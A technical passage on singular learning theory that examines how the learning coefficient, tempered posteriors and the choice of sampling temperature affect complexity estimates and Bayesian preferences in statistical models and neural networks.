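Watanabe (2010) studied a very similar example in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, with the same excess loss of w⁴/2 and the same variance of about w². He calls a problem renormalizable if, near the optimum, a parameter's excess loss is at least a positive constant times the KL divergence between the best distribution and that parameter's distribution. The loss must therefore rise whenever the predictions move away from the best ones. In the parabola model, the largest constant is 1 − 2c for c between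 0 and 1/2, so the problem is no longer renormalizable at c = 1/2. Watanabe proves that renormalizable problems satisfy the variance bound.

A loss can be flat for two reasons. A network may have redundant weights, so that changing them leaves every prediction the same. Then f is zero in that direction, which does not violate the condition. The loss may also be flat because better predictions on some observations offset worse ones on others. This flatness violates the condition, and it cannot occur at the optimum of a realizable model.

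### Volume, free energy and prediction error

The learning coefficient λ has three roles, and not all of them depend on the condition. As a measure of volume, it needs only weak assumptions. If the expected loss is analytic (a power series describes it near every point) and the weights lie in a bounded region, λ exists and is a positive rational number. Its definition involves no data, so sampling noise cannot affect it. At c = 1/2, the excess loss is w⁴/2 and λ is 1/4, whatever the variance of f.

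The free energy does depend on the condition. Watanabe (2024) explains in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that without it the noise in the total loss can exceed the average, and the free energy behaves differently in large samples. We can work out how for c = 1/2. Suppose the average of the first measurement is ξ standard errors away from zero. Apart from a smaller term, the total training loss at w, minus the total at w = 0, is

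n·w⁴/2 − √n·ξ·w.

Its minimum is at w = (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3), where the loss is lower than at w = 0 by about 0.6 × ξ^(4/3) × n^(1/3) nats. Averaging over data sets gives

free energy ≈ n × loss − 0.49·n^(1/3) + (1/3) log n,

instead of n × loss + (1/4) log n. With a million observations, the new term is −49 nats, while (1/4) log n is only 3.5. Even the coefficient of log n is not λ. The noise moves the training minimum away from zero to a place where the training loss is quadratic, and that changes the volume that counts.

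The third role is in prediction error, which depends on more than λ even if the condition holds. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) explains that λ determines how the free energy grows, while the singular fluctuation ν affects prediction but does not appear in the free energy expansion. At exponent one, the expected excess log-loss is about λ/n for the Bayesian average forecast and, according to Watanabe's 2010 paper, (λ + ν)/n for a single parameter drawn from the posterior. In the parabola model with c = 0.49, these are 0.5/n and 25.5/n.

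A trained network uses a single setting of the weights, so its error on new data can be much larger than λ suggests. In the same example, the excess loss of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 25/n in large samples. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the connection between λ and prediction error carries over from Bayesian averages to networks trained in the usual way.

When the condition fails, the formulas for prediction change as well. In Watanabe's example, the losses approach their limits at the rate n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. At exponent one, the average forecast has a lower expected log-loss than the best single distribution, while a parameter drawn from the posterior has a higher one. In the parabola model at c = 1/2 and a million observations, we find the average forecast beats the best distribution by about 0.000016 nats per observation. Under the usual formula,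 it would be worse by 0.00000025.

Watanabe shows that, apart from smaller terms, the expected loss on new data equals the training loss plus β times the average, over observations, of the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. This holds in both the ordinary case and his example, so researchers can still estimate prediction error in the example, although they can no longer calculate it from λ and ν.

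### Several best distributions

Nagayasu and Watanabe studied models in which several different distributions are equally close to the truth. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) prove in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* that, if there are finitely many and the condition holds around each one separately,

expected free energy ≈ n × loss − μ√n + λ̂ log n.

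The leading terms come from chance differences in how well the best distributions fit the data. These distributions all have the same expected loss, but on any particular data set one fits better than the others, and the posterior gives that one more weight. Its advantage in total log-loss is of order √n, so the term −μ√n eventually far exceeds λ̂ log n in magnitude. With two best distributions, μ = √(V/(2π)), where V is the variance of the difference between their log-losses on one observation. λ̂ averages the learning coefficients at the optima, weighted by how often each optimum fits best, so it need not equal the coefficient of any single optimum.

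Their example is a regression in which the true curve looks like a trapezium. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −2 to −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The inputs are spread evenly over this range. The model is an S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b), which can only rise or only fall, so it can follow one of the two slopes but not both. The best parameters (a, b) are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), one for each slope, and by symmetry they have the same expected loss.

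λ is 1 at each optimum, because the model has two parameters and is regular there. In their numerical experiment the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Using those settings, we calculate that μ is about 1.8. At 100 observations the new term is then about −18 nats, compared with 4.6 for λ log n. At 10,000 observations it is about −180, compared with 9.2.

A free energy this low is hypercompression, in which the Bayesian forecast predicts better than the best single distribution. It also occurred in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, but their problem had a unique best distribution, and ordinary Bayes eventually recovered. With an exact tie, there is no unique best distribution to converge to, and the forecast's lead over the tied distributions keeps growing. When the earlier coin model with biases of 0.25 and 0.75 is applied to a fair coin, μ is 0.44, so the expected lead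 after 10,000 tosses is about 44 nats.

Nagayasu and Watanabe also show that the expected loss on the next observation is μ/(2√n) lower than that of the best distribution, assuming this loss has a regular expansion in n. For the S-shaped curve at 10,000 observations, the difference is about 0.009 nats. This improves prediction, but it also means that the free energy can't be used to measure λ unless the √n term is known.

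A local estimate avoids this problem, because Lau and colleagues need relatively finite variance only in the region around the chosen minimum. In the parabola model with c = 1, the estimate around w = 0.71 should therefore be close to 1/2, even though another optimum at −0.71 gives different predictions. Their derivation of the local free energy also requires that no equally good setting in the region have a smaller learning coefficient than the chosen minimum.

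The sampler also has to stay in the region. For c = 1, the expected loss at w = 0, between the two optima, is 0.125 nats above the minimum. Multiplying this by nβ = 72,000 gives a barrier of 9,000 nats, which no run will cross. At nβ = 30, a value Carroll and colleagues used for networks, the barrier is only 3.75 nats, and a long run would cross it unless the pull towards the starting point were strong enough to stop it. For c = 1/2, a local estimate does not help, because the condition fails around the single optimum.

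### What the estimator gives when the condition fails

The usual estimate of the learning coefficient λ is β times the average rise in total training loss above a baseline. In theory the baseline is the loss at the KL-nearest parameter, here w = 0. In practice it is the loss at the trained network, which is close to a minimum of the training loss. We can compute both versions for c = 1/2, a million observations and a flat prior, where the true λ is 1/4. Suppose the average of the first measurement is one standard error above zero and the average of the second is exactly right.

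| β | nβ | Estimate from the training minimum | Estimate from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | −59 |
| 0.072 (1/log n) | 72,000 | 0.54 | −3.8 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

At β = 1/log n, neither baseline gives the right answer. Noise moves the training minimum from w = 0 to w = 0.079. The training loss is nearly quadratic around that point, and the tempered posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so its samples look like those from an ordinary one-parameter model with λ = 1/2. With w = 0 as the baseline, the estimate is negative because the training loss there is 59.5 nats above its minimum. Multiplying by β reduces this gap to 4.3, still much larger than λ.

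A researcher who saw the negative number would know something was wrong, but nobody can compute it without knowing the KL-nearest parameter. The researcher would instead see 0.54, which is twice the true value but looks reasonable. Computing the average loss at two temperatures, as Watanabe did to avoid choosing a baseline, would not help. Both values of β are large enough for the sampler to follow the noisy minimum, so the result would again be slightly above 1/2.

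WBIC is better at its original task, approximating the free energy. With a flat prior between −1 and 1, the free energy in this example is 54.5 nats below the total training loss at w = 0, and WBIC is reasonably close at 52.0 nats below that loss. The error arises when one assumes that the free energy has the form n × loss + λ log n and solves for λ.

With β = 0.0001, both baselines give almost exactly 1/4. The sampler now covers values of w from about −0.4 to 0.4, and over that range the w⁴ term is much larger than the noise.

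### How much tempering is enough

We can find a general rule by comparing the excess loss with its sampling noise. Suppose the variance of f is roughly proportional to its average raised to a power κ between 0 and 1, as in the Bernstein condition. Then:

1. At inverse temperature β, the sampler visits parameters whose average excess loss is about λ/(nβ). Over n observations this adds up to λ/β.
2. The variance of f at such parameters is proportional to (λ/(nβ))^κ, so the noise in the total is proportional to √n × (λ/(nβ))^(κ/2).
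3. Dividing the noise by the total gives a ratio proportional to n^((1−κ)/2) × β^((2−κ)/2).

The ratio is small only if β is far below n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)).

| κ | β must be far below | Limit on β for n = 10⁶ | Limit on nβ for n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | does not depend on n | proportional to n |
| 1/2 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The table omits constants that depend on the model, so its limits on β are only orders of magnitude. Relatively finite variance is the case κ = 1, which *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) describes as the "easiest" for learning. In that case, any β that shrinks to zero, including 1/log n, is eventually small enough. For every smaller κ, 1/log n is eventually too large, by a factor that grows with n. At n = 10¹², 1/log n is 0.036, while the limit for κ = 1/2 is 0.0001.

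The parabola model at c = 1/2 has κ = 1/2, because the variance is about w² and the average is w⁴/2. For a million observations, the rule then limits β to about 0.01. This agrees with the table, where the estimates are wrong at β = 0.01, much better at 0.001, and accurate at 0.0001. With two different best distributions, κ = 0, since the average of f can be zero when its variance is not. In that case, β must be far below 1/√n for a sampler that covers both optima to give them equal weight despite the noise. The κ = 0 case always holds for bounded losses, so they never require a stricter limit than this one.

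The limits have the same exponents as the best learning rates under the Bernstein condition because both calculations balance the same quantities. The rule for β amounts to keeping the sampler's typical excess loss, λ/(nβ), well above n^(−1/(2−κ)), the excess loss that a learner can reach under that condition. Below that level, the data are not enough to distinguish good parameters from those that fit the sample well by chance, and the sampler's results reflect the shape of the sampling noise.

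κ is unknown in practice. For bounded losses, SafeBayes can find a learning rate suited to the best available κ without being told what it is, as Grünwald and Mehta note. The standard estimator of λ has no comparable step, because its choice of β = 1/log n takes κ = 1 for granted.

The product nβ must also be large enough to keep the samples close to the minimum. If κ is 1/2 and there are a million observations, nβ can range from perhaps 100 to 1,000. Later studies of networks used values of 30 and 1,000, which are of this order, though the researchers chose them for other reasons, such as the stability of the sampler. If relatively finite variance fails for those networks, such low values of nβ would give more accurate results than the theoretically recommended β = 1/log n.

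### Exact failure and near-failure

In the parabola model, the single-optimum failure occurs only at c = 1/2. Two optima can occur over a range of c, but only because the first true mean is exactly zero, which makes the problem symmetric. Nagayasu and Watanabe's example also relies on symmetry, and a slightly steeper slope on one side of the trapezium would leave a single best curve.

Exact failure therefore requires a coincidence or a symmetry. The most familiar of a network's many symmetries are harmless because they change the weights but not the predictions, as when two hidden units are exchanged along with their connections. A symmetry in the data can cause failure. Suppose a task looks the same after mirroring every image, and a network is too small to learn all of it. A network that has learned one half may then have the same expected loss as its mirror image, even though the two make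 different predictions.

Failing by a small margin requires no such coincidence, and in a finite sample it has much the same effect. Take c = 0.49, where the model is regular and every theorem applies. The true λ is now 1/2. With the same million observations and one-standard-error fluctuation, we get:

| c | True λ | β = 1/log n, from the training minimum | β = 1/log n, from w = 0 | β = 0.0001, either baseline |
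|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 | −3.8 | about 0.25 |

Changing c by 0.01 doubles the true learning coefficient but hardly changes the estimates a researcher could compute. For both models, the estimate of λ is about 1/2 at β = 1/log n and about 1/4 at β = 0.0001.

The second result occurs because the loss at c = 0.49 is quadratic only very close to the minimum. The quadratic and quartic terms are equal when the excess loss is 0.0004 nats. The sampler's average excess loss at nβ = 100 is about 0.0027 nats, well outside the quadratic region, so the estimate reflects the w⁴ shape that dominates there. The value 0.27 fairly describes the volume at that tolerance, but it is not λ.

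More data help only if β is small enough. With β = 1/log n and w = 0 as the baseline, a one-standard-error fluctuation produces an error of about −25/log n for large n, where 25 is the singular fluctuation. Reducing this error to 0.1 in magnitude would take more than 10¹⁰⁸ observations. With β = 0.001 and 100 million observations, the estimates from both baselines come within about 0.06 of the true value.

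Near-ties between distributions behave the same way. If one distribution is better than another by δ nats per observation, and the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of s, the data don't reliably favor the better one until n is well above (s/δ)². Suppose the true means in the parabola model are 0.001 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The optimum with positive w is then slightly better, but s/δ is about 1,000, so the free energy behaves as if the two optima were tied up to about a million observations.

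This affects the use of λ to predict which solution the posterior prefers. In the earlier comparison between regions with λ = 50 and λ = 40, the preference switched at about 117,000 observations. If the two regions make different predictions, and the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per observation, the noise in the total difference at that sample size is about 34 nats. The complexity penalties differ by 117 nats, so the switch could happen noticeably earlier or later on a particular data set. With a standard deviation of 1 nat, the noise would be about 340 nats and would often determine which region the posterior prefers.

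Nobody has established how close the theory comes to failing for real networks. Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures in a language model, so there are many directions in which the average loss hardly changes. If the losses for individual examples also hardly change in those directions, the weights are redundant and the theory is well supported. If the individual losses change a lot but the changes cancel out, the network resembles the parabola model near c = 1/2.

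The singular fluctuation distinguishes these cases because it measures how much the loss on each observation varies over the posterior. In the parabola model, it rises from 0.5 to 25 as c goes from 0 to 0.49. In Watanabe's example, where the condition fails, the posterior variance of the loss, summed over all observations, grows as n^(1/3) instead of approaching a constant. A researcher could look for such growth by repeating the calculation at the same β on training sets of different sizes.

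## Whether the learning rate and the sampling temperature are the same quantity

The learning rate η and the inverse temperature β are exponents in the same formula, but people choose them for different purposes, and no theorem makes them equal. A statistician chooses η to get a posterior worth reporting or acting on. A researcher estimating a learning coefficient λ chooses β to make that estimate accurate and doesn't otherwise use the posterior. The difference matters for claims about simplicity because the exponent changes how heavily complexity counts. In an example below with a million observations, the posterior favours the more complex of two solutions at an exponent of 1 and the simpler one at 0.1.

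### One formula, two purposes

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, say that Watanabe's inverse temperature "can be identified with our learning rate". This is algebraically correct, but the β in the integral they discuss is a constant, and their learning rate has to be small enough for a Bernstein condition to give fast convergence. The inverse temperature 1/log n comes from a different requirement, that the average loss under one tempered posterior match the free energy at exponent one.

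| | Learning rate η | Inverse temperature β |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A posterior for predictions or intervals | An estimate of the free energy or of λ |
| How people choose it | Predictive loss, coverage or matched information | 1/log n in theory, often a stable sampler in practice |
| Influence of the true distribution | Often large | None on 1/log n |
| As n grows | Constant in easier problems, falling in harder ones | 1/log n falls to zero, while nβ grows |
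| If the model is correct | Can stay at 1 | Still 1/log n |

The last row shows the clearest difference between them. With a correct model, the main reason for a small η disappears, although there is still a technical reason to go slightly below one. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* cites Walker and Hjort's 2001 proof that the posterior then converges to the truth under weaker conditions on the prior. An exponent of 0.99 is enough. However, β generally still has to shrink to suppress the sampling noise in the training loss.

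In practice, β can depend on choices unrelated to statistics, such as the sampler's batch size. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) sets nβ to m/log m, where m is the number of examples in each batch. With the standard n/log n, a larger data set requires smaller steps, larger batches and longer runs. With m/log m, a batch of 1,024 examples gives an nβ of about 148 whether the data set has a million examples or a billion.

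### Why similar numbers prove nothing

With 100 observations, 1/log n is 0.22. In the polynomial regression with 100 points, Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. These values are within a factor of two, but they depend on different things.

With 10,000 observations, 1/log n falls to 0.11. The critical learning rate in that regression is 0.5 at every sample size when the noise variance is held at its best value. Removing the easy points makes the model correct and raises the critical rate to 1, but doesn't change the formula 1/log n.

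An exact match is also easy to construct. A normal mean with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4.6 has a critical rate of 0.22, which equals 1/log n only at 100 observations. The constant in 1/log n can also be changed when estimating λ, since the theory allows β₀/log n for other positive constants β₀. With β₀ = 1.84, the value at 100 observations is 0.4.

A large difference between the numbers would not be a contradiction either, because they estimate different things. The two theories are connected through the Bernstein exponent κ, which limits how large η and β can safely be as n grows. Testing for a closer link would require varying the sample size and the true distribution separately and checking whether the best values of η and β move together.

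### Can 1/log n be an update of beliefs?

Any fixed exponent satisfies the two-batch requirement of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, but an exponent of 1/log n does not. After 100 observations the exponent is 0.217, so they count as 21.7 observations. After 200 it is 0.189, so the first hundred count as 18.9. An analyst who kept only the first posterior would have to reduce the weight of the old data before adding the new.

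With an exponent of 1/log n, the odds on a hypothesis can fall even when new data favour it. Suppose the coin model allows biases of 0.5 and 0.8, with even prior odds, and the first 100 tosses give 60 heads. The odds on 0.5 are then 6.3 to one. The next 100 tosses give 66 heads, which very slightly favours 0.5, yet the odds on 0.5 fall to 5.1 to one because the smaller exponent applies to all 200 tosses.

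*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) gives a test of whether a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior under some likelihood with the same prior. To pass, the sum of exp(−η × loss) over all possible observations must be the same for every parameter value. A normal model with an unknown mean and a fixed assumed variance passes, and its tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for a noise variance multiplied by 1/η. With η = 1/log n and an assumed variance of 1, the implied variance is 4.6 at 100 observations and 13.8 at a million. Someone with these beliefs would have to think each observation was noisier just because there were more of them. The coin model fails the test, because at η = 0.217 the sum is 1.72 for a bias of 0.5 and 1.66 for a bias of 0.8.

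An analyst who plans to collect a million observations could restore coherence by using 0.072, the value of 1/log n at that sample size, from the start, but the coherence argument gives no reason to prefer that number to any other. These objections don't apply when 1/log n is used to estimate λ, because the researcher computes the posterior for a fixed data set and never updates it.

The same objection applies to any η that depends on n, including the slowly falling learning rate that Syring and Martin recommend. It also applies to Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior. With a = 100, the first hundred observations count as 50 when they are the only data and as about 33 once there are 200 in total. The coarsened posterior has a good defence, at least in the example with a normal mean. All the observations share a systematic error, so new data can change what the old data imply. An analyst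 who kept a joint distribution for the mean and the error could update it coherently.

The derivation of the exponent 1/log n assumes independent observations, so researchers do not use it to correct for correlated noise. One can still invent a similar defence for it. If the noise in two observations k places apart has a correlation of 1/(2k), the variance of the average shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, and an exponent of 1/log n gives intervals of about the right width.

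The two uses come closest when researchers hold nβ constant. In large samples, Miller and Dunson's exponent is about a/n, so a sampler with nβ = 148 uses nearly the same exponent as a coarsened posterior with a = 148. In both cases, the sampled parameters have losses within a roughly fixed tolerance of the minimum, however much data there is. But Miller and Dunson choose a to express how much error they expect in the data, whereas the 148 comes from the batch size. A researcher who chose nβ based on how much model error to tolerate would be using it for much the same purpose as Miller and Dunson use a.

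### How the exponent changes the preference for simplicity

To compare exponents, it helps to use the free energy per unit of exponent, which *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* defines as

free energy at η = −(1/η) × ln(prior average of exp(−η × total loss)).

The earlier volume argument, with ηn in place of n, gives

free energy at η ≈ n × loss + (λ/η) log(ηn).

The loss term doesn't depend on η, but the complexity term grows as η falls. With a learning coefficient of λ = 10 and a million observations, the complexity term is 138 nats at η = 1 and 1,151 nats at η = 0.1, even though λ is the same in both cases.

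Now suppose a network has two solutions. One has a loss that is 0.001 nats lower per observation, and the other has a λ that is lower by 50. The posterior favours the simpler solution as long as

0.001 × n < (50/η) log(ηn).

Multiplying both sides by η leaves only the product ηn, so the preference always switches at the same effective sample size, about 670,000.

| Exponent | Observations at which the preference switches |
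|---|---|
| 10 | 67,000 |
| 1 | 670,000 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 6.7 million |
| 1/log n | 10.9 million |

With a million observations, the ordinary posterior favours the more complex solution by 309 nats, while the posterior at η = 0.1 favours the simpler one by 476 nats. Both margins are overwhelming, since even 10 nats means odds of 22,000 to one. Whether the posterior favours the simpler solution therefore depends on the exponent η. The calculation leaves out constants and sampling noise, which can move the point where the preference switches on a particular data set.

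In the last row of the table, a posterior tempered at 1/log n favours the simpler solution between 670,000 and 10.9 million observations, while the ordinary posterior favours the more complex one. So if a sampler at this temperature drifts to a simpler solution, that does not show that ordinary Bayesian inference would prefer it. The two posteriors can favour different solutions even though WBIC uses the tempered one to approximate the ordinary free energy.

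McAlinn and Takanashi raise a separate problem with using free energies as evidence. Adding a function of the data alone to the loss changes the free energy but not the posterior. Outside ordinary Bayes, nothing fixes that function, so comparing the free energies of models with different losses has no definite meaning. The function cancels when comparing two solutions of the same network with the same loss. The exponent still affects that comparison, and McAlinn and Takanashi treat it as part of the specification of the decision, to be set along with the loss.

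### Reading the whole range of temperatures

If the posterior favours different solutions at different exponents, one could study the whole range instead of looking for a single correct value. Dmitry Vaintrob argues for this in the first of a series of posts on the tempered posterior. He treats a network, very roughly, as a collection of circuits, each of which improves performance but takes some complexity to store. A program that conjugates French verbs might have a general circuit for regular verbs and a separate one for each irregular verb. If memory is limited, it makes sense to keep the regular rule and drop the exceptions. Raising the temperature should have a similar effect, removing the circuits that give the least improvement for their complexity.

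Suppose a language model has learned a common rule, which lowers its loss by 0.1 nats and adds 20 to λ, and a rare rule, which lowers its loss by 0.001 nats and adds 50. The formula for two solutions then implies that the posterior keeps the common rule if nβ is above about 1,460 and the rare rule if nβ is above about 670,000. The table shows what the two kinds of estimator described earlier would give, ignoring the rest of the network.

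| nβ | Rules the posterior keeps | Estimate from the variance of the loss | Estimate from the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Neither | 0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | Common | 20 | 30 |
| 72,000 | Common | 20 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | Both | 70 | 70 |

The estimate from the variance forms a staircase, with a step wherever a rule appears. The estimate from the average loss is harder to interpret, because its baseline is the loss of the trained network, which has both rules. At nβ = 72,000, losing the rare rule adds 72,000 × 0.001 = 72 to the estimate. These figures also assume the sampler runs long enough to lose the rule. A short run or a strong pull towards the trained weights could leave both rules in place and give an estimate of 70.

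Changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves λ unchanged, but it can change an estimate of λ because the estimate describes the volume at a particular tolerance, as in the parabola model. A curve of such estimates is therefore not strictly a curve of learning coefficients.

Vaintrob also explains why the data set limits which circuits can be detected. A network can always memorise a single example, which improves its average performance by about 1/n and adds a roughly fixed amount of complexity. Circuits that improve performance by less than this relative to their complexity are indistinguishable from memorisation. He relates this limit to the temperature in Watanabe's theory, ignoring logarithmic factors. At β = 1/log n, the temperature on the scale of average loss is (log n)/n, which for a million examples is about 14 times the memorisation limit. The rare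 rule lies between the two. With a million examples, the ordinary posterior keeps it, so it is worth its complexity, but the posterior at β = 1/log n drops it.

The case for treating 1/log n as the one right temperature for a network is not strong, because its derivation assumes relatively finite variance and a sampler that explores the full posterior, and a real network may satisfy neither assumption. But the alternative has less theory behind it. Vaintrob acknowledges that networks may not divide neatly into circuits. A reply to his post relates the idea to rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information one must keep to stay within a given error, and says that in general any pattern of transitions is possible. A clean staircase is therefore a hypothesis to test on each network.

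*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* supports the idea that temperature sets the resolution of an estimate. It breaks the statistics of text into patterns of different strength. For a pair of adjacent words, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability 0.01 has strength 0.1. Under certain conditions, removing the weaker patterns from the data barely changes the estimate of λ. Raising β brings rarer pairs into the estimate.

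Those conditions may not hold in practice. At the settings the paper reports for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, including nβ = 10, the curvature of the loss has to be below 30. The paper cites a measured curvature of 150 in a much smaller image network and reports finding no measurements for large language models. It also notes that researchers had hardly studied the effect of varying β, except to tune the sampler.

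Cullen and colleagues use several temperatures for the opposite purpose. They plot their estimates against 1/log(nβ), fit a line and extrapolate it to 1/log(nβ) = 0, which should remove a bias that shrinks slowly as nβ grows. This works if there is one λ and the estimates approach it smoothly. If the estimates change in steps, a straight line mixes several levels of detail, and the extrapolated value may not describe any of them.

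### General Bayes in singular learning theory

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a paper in singular learning theory, calls the distribution its sampler explores a Gibbs posterior and cites Bissiri and colleagues' work on general Bayesian inference. The formula matches, but Bissiri and colleagues' argument about beliefs does not apply, because the term that pulls the sampler towards the trained weights acts like a normal prior centred on those weights, and nobody could have held that prior before seeing the data.

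Wang and Yang define the learning coefficient λ for any suitably smooth loss, not only log-loss. They average the excess loss, raised to a power s, over the prior, then extend the result to negative s and find the largest s at which it becomes infinite. λ is minus that value. For an excess loss of w² and a flat prior between −1 and 1, the average is 1/(2s + 1), which is infinite at s = −1/2, so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ it is 1/(4s + 1), so λ = 1/4. The volume calculation gave the same values. Wang and Yang also use λ to bound the expected excess loss of a parameter drawn from a Gibbs posterior, whose exponent is a learning rate. The bound shrinks roughly as (λ log n)/n.

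*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces log-loss with regret. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. A policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best attainable. The paper defines a Gibbs posterior over policies, proportional to the prior times exp(−nβ × estimated regret). The episodes used for the estimate may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the paper weights each one by its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

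The paper mainly assumes, for the free-energy formula to carry over, that no episode can do better than an optimal policy does on average from the same starting point. An episode's regret is then never negative, so good luck in some episodes can't cancel bad results in others. A policy with a small average regret must therefore give a low probability to every bad episode, and the sampling noise shrinks along with the average. This means β does not have to go to zero at an optimal policy. An exponent of one could be used both for updating and for estimating λ, which is not generally true with log-loss.

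In the paper's experiment, a simulated mouse learns to find cheese on a grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner but can be anywhere. Training typically passed through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimates of the local learning coefficient in these stages were 28, 126 and 329. Regret fell sharply at each transition.

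The theory predicts this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The experiment does not test the formula for when the switch should happen, because we still don't know how the posterior relates to ordinary training. The theory is also less secure for the first two stages, where the policies are not optimal and the analogue of relatively finite variance may fail.

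The paper calculates the switch between two policies with the exponent η set to 1. But regret, like the distances to the clinic, has no natural scale. If the cheese were worth ten points instead of one, the switch would come after a tenth as many episodes, the same effect as raising η from 1 to 10.

The paper also argues from the formula that a posterior can assign more probability to a simple policy with unwanted behaviour than to a more complex one that does what the designer intended. The mouse that heads for the corner is a small example. This can happen at any exponent, but the amount of experience needed to reverse it depends on both the exponent and the units of reward.

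## Which complexity claims about neural networks tempering supports

A complexity estimate at a stated temperature supports claims about how the loss changes around a network's trained weights. Claims that the network will predict new data well, or that it has learned a simple rule, need further premises, whatever the temperature. The table lists six claims about two networks, A and B.

| Claim | Does stating the temperature help? | What else the claim needs |
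|---|---|---|
| The loss is flat around A's weights at this scale | Yes, it sets the scale | A sampler that has settled and stays near those weights |
| A is simpler than B under the same sampling settings | Yes, the comparison depends on it | The same ranking at other temperatures |
| A Bayesian learner would prefer A | Only if it is the learner's own exponent | The losses, the sample size and the parts of the free energy that λ leaves out |
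| A will predict new data better | A little | A link between λ and the test error of a trained network |
| Gradient training prefers A | No | Evidence that training picks solutions as the posterior does |
| A computes a simpler function | No | A link between the volume of weights and the simplicity of the function |

### Flatness at a stated scale

Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss over the sampled weights. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means an average rise of 3.3 nats.

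For a language model, 3.3 nats per token is a lot, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 on the Pythia language models and got estimates in the hundreds. They define the loss as an average per token, so the sampled networks must have predicted text far worse than the trained ones. The estimates therefore describe a wide region in which the network has lost much of what it learned. Urdshals and colleagues list the size of the estimates as a problem, because the estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions of weights and for models with billions.

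Ji and colleagues counted a change to Pythia-1B's weights as local only if it moved the predictions by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, the loss by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The usual sampler stayed within these limits only if the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to overwhelm the effect of the loss. They therefore used small random changes to the weights and computed the curvatures directly. When the changes were about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, a quadratic formula predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%. A claim of flatness on this scale is well supported and doesn't require the model to be correct.

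### Comparing networks under the same settings

Nobody knows the true λ of a network trained on real data, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates between networks using the same sampler settings. They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each experiment they varied one training setting: the size of the training steps, the number of images in each batch, or the momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

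Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs, so the networks could be told apart by the estimate but not by the loss. This was early evidence that the estimate reflects something relevant in networks trained on real data. But the experiment does not separate complexity from other effects of the training settings, such as changes in the networks' confidence.

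A network can get a lower complexity estimate merely because it has become more confident in its answers, even under identical sampler settings. Suppose a weight shifts the log-odds of the correct label one for one, and the network gives that label probability p on every image. The curvature of the loss is then p(1 − p). With 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600. By the formula for a quadratic loss with γ = 1, the weight contributes 0.50 to the estimate at p = 0.9, 0.41 at p = 0.999 and 0.02 at p = 0.99999.

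Lau and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on large weights, and a stronger penalty again went with a lower estimate. This is weaker evidence because they left the penalty out of the loss used for sampling, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of that loss. The sampler could then find weights with a lower loss than the starting point, which pushes the estimate down, and a stronger penalty makes such weights easier to find.

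### Compression of language models

Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimate against a practical measure of complexity, how much a network can be compressed. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at several points in training. Their main compression method rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. They recorded the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats, so a higher number means a less compressible network.

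Networks with higher complexity estimates were less compressible. Over selected ranges of training, a straight-line fit for each model explained at least 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because estimates rise and compressibility falls as training goes on, and any two quantities that change steadily together will be highly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted compressibility against the training step, and the curves looked much the same. A stronger test would compare networks that have trained equally long but have different estimates.

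Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly followed the same pattern, but in the largest model compressibility stopped changing late in training while the estimate kept rising. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also fitted the pattern, but adding the same amount to every weight fitted it less clearly, probably because the weights grow during training. Removing attention heads, which move information between tokens, gave curves too irregular to use.

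The theory behind the comparison starts from volume. Suppose a network has d weights and we round each to a grid with spacing h. The rounding cell has volume hᵈ, and it should be no larger than the region where the loss rises by less than ε, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives

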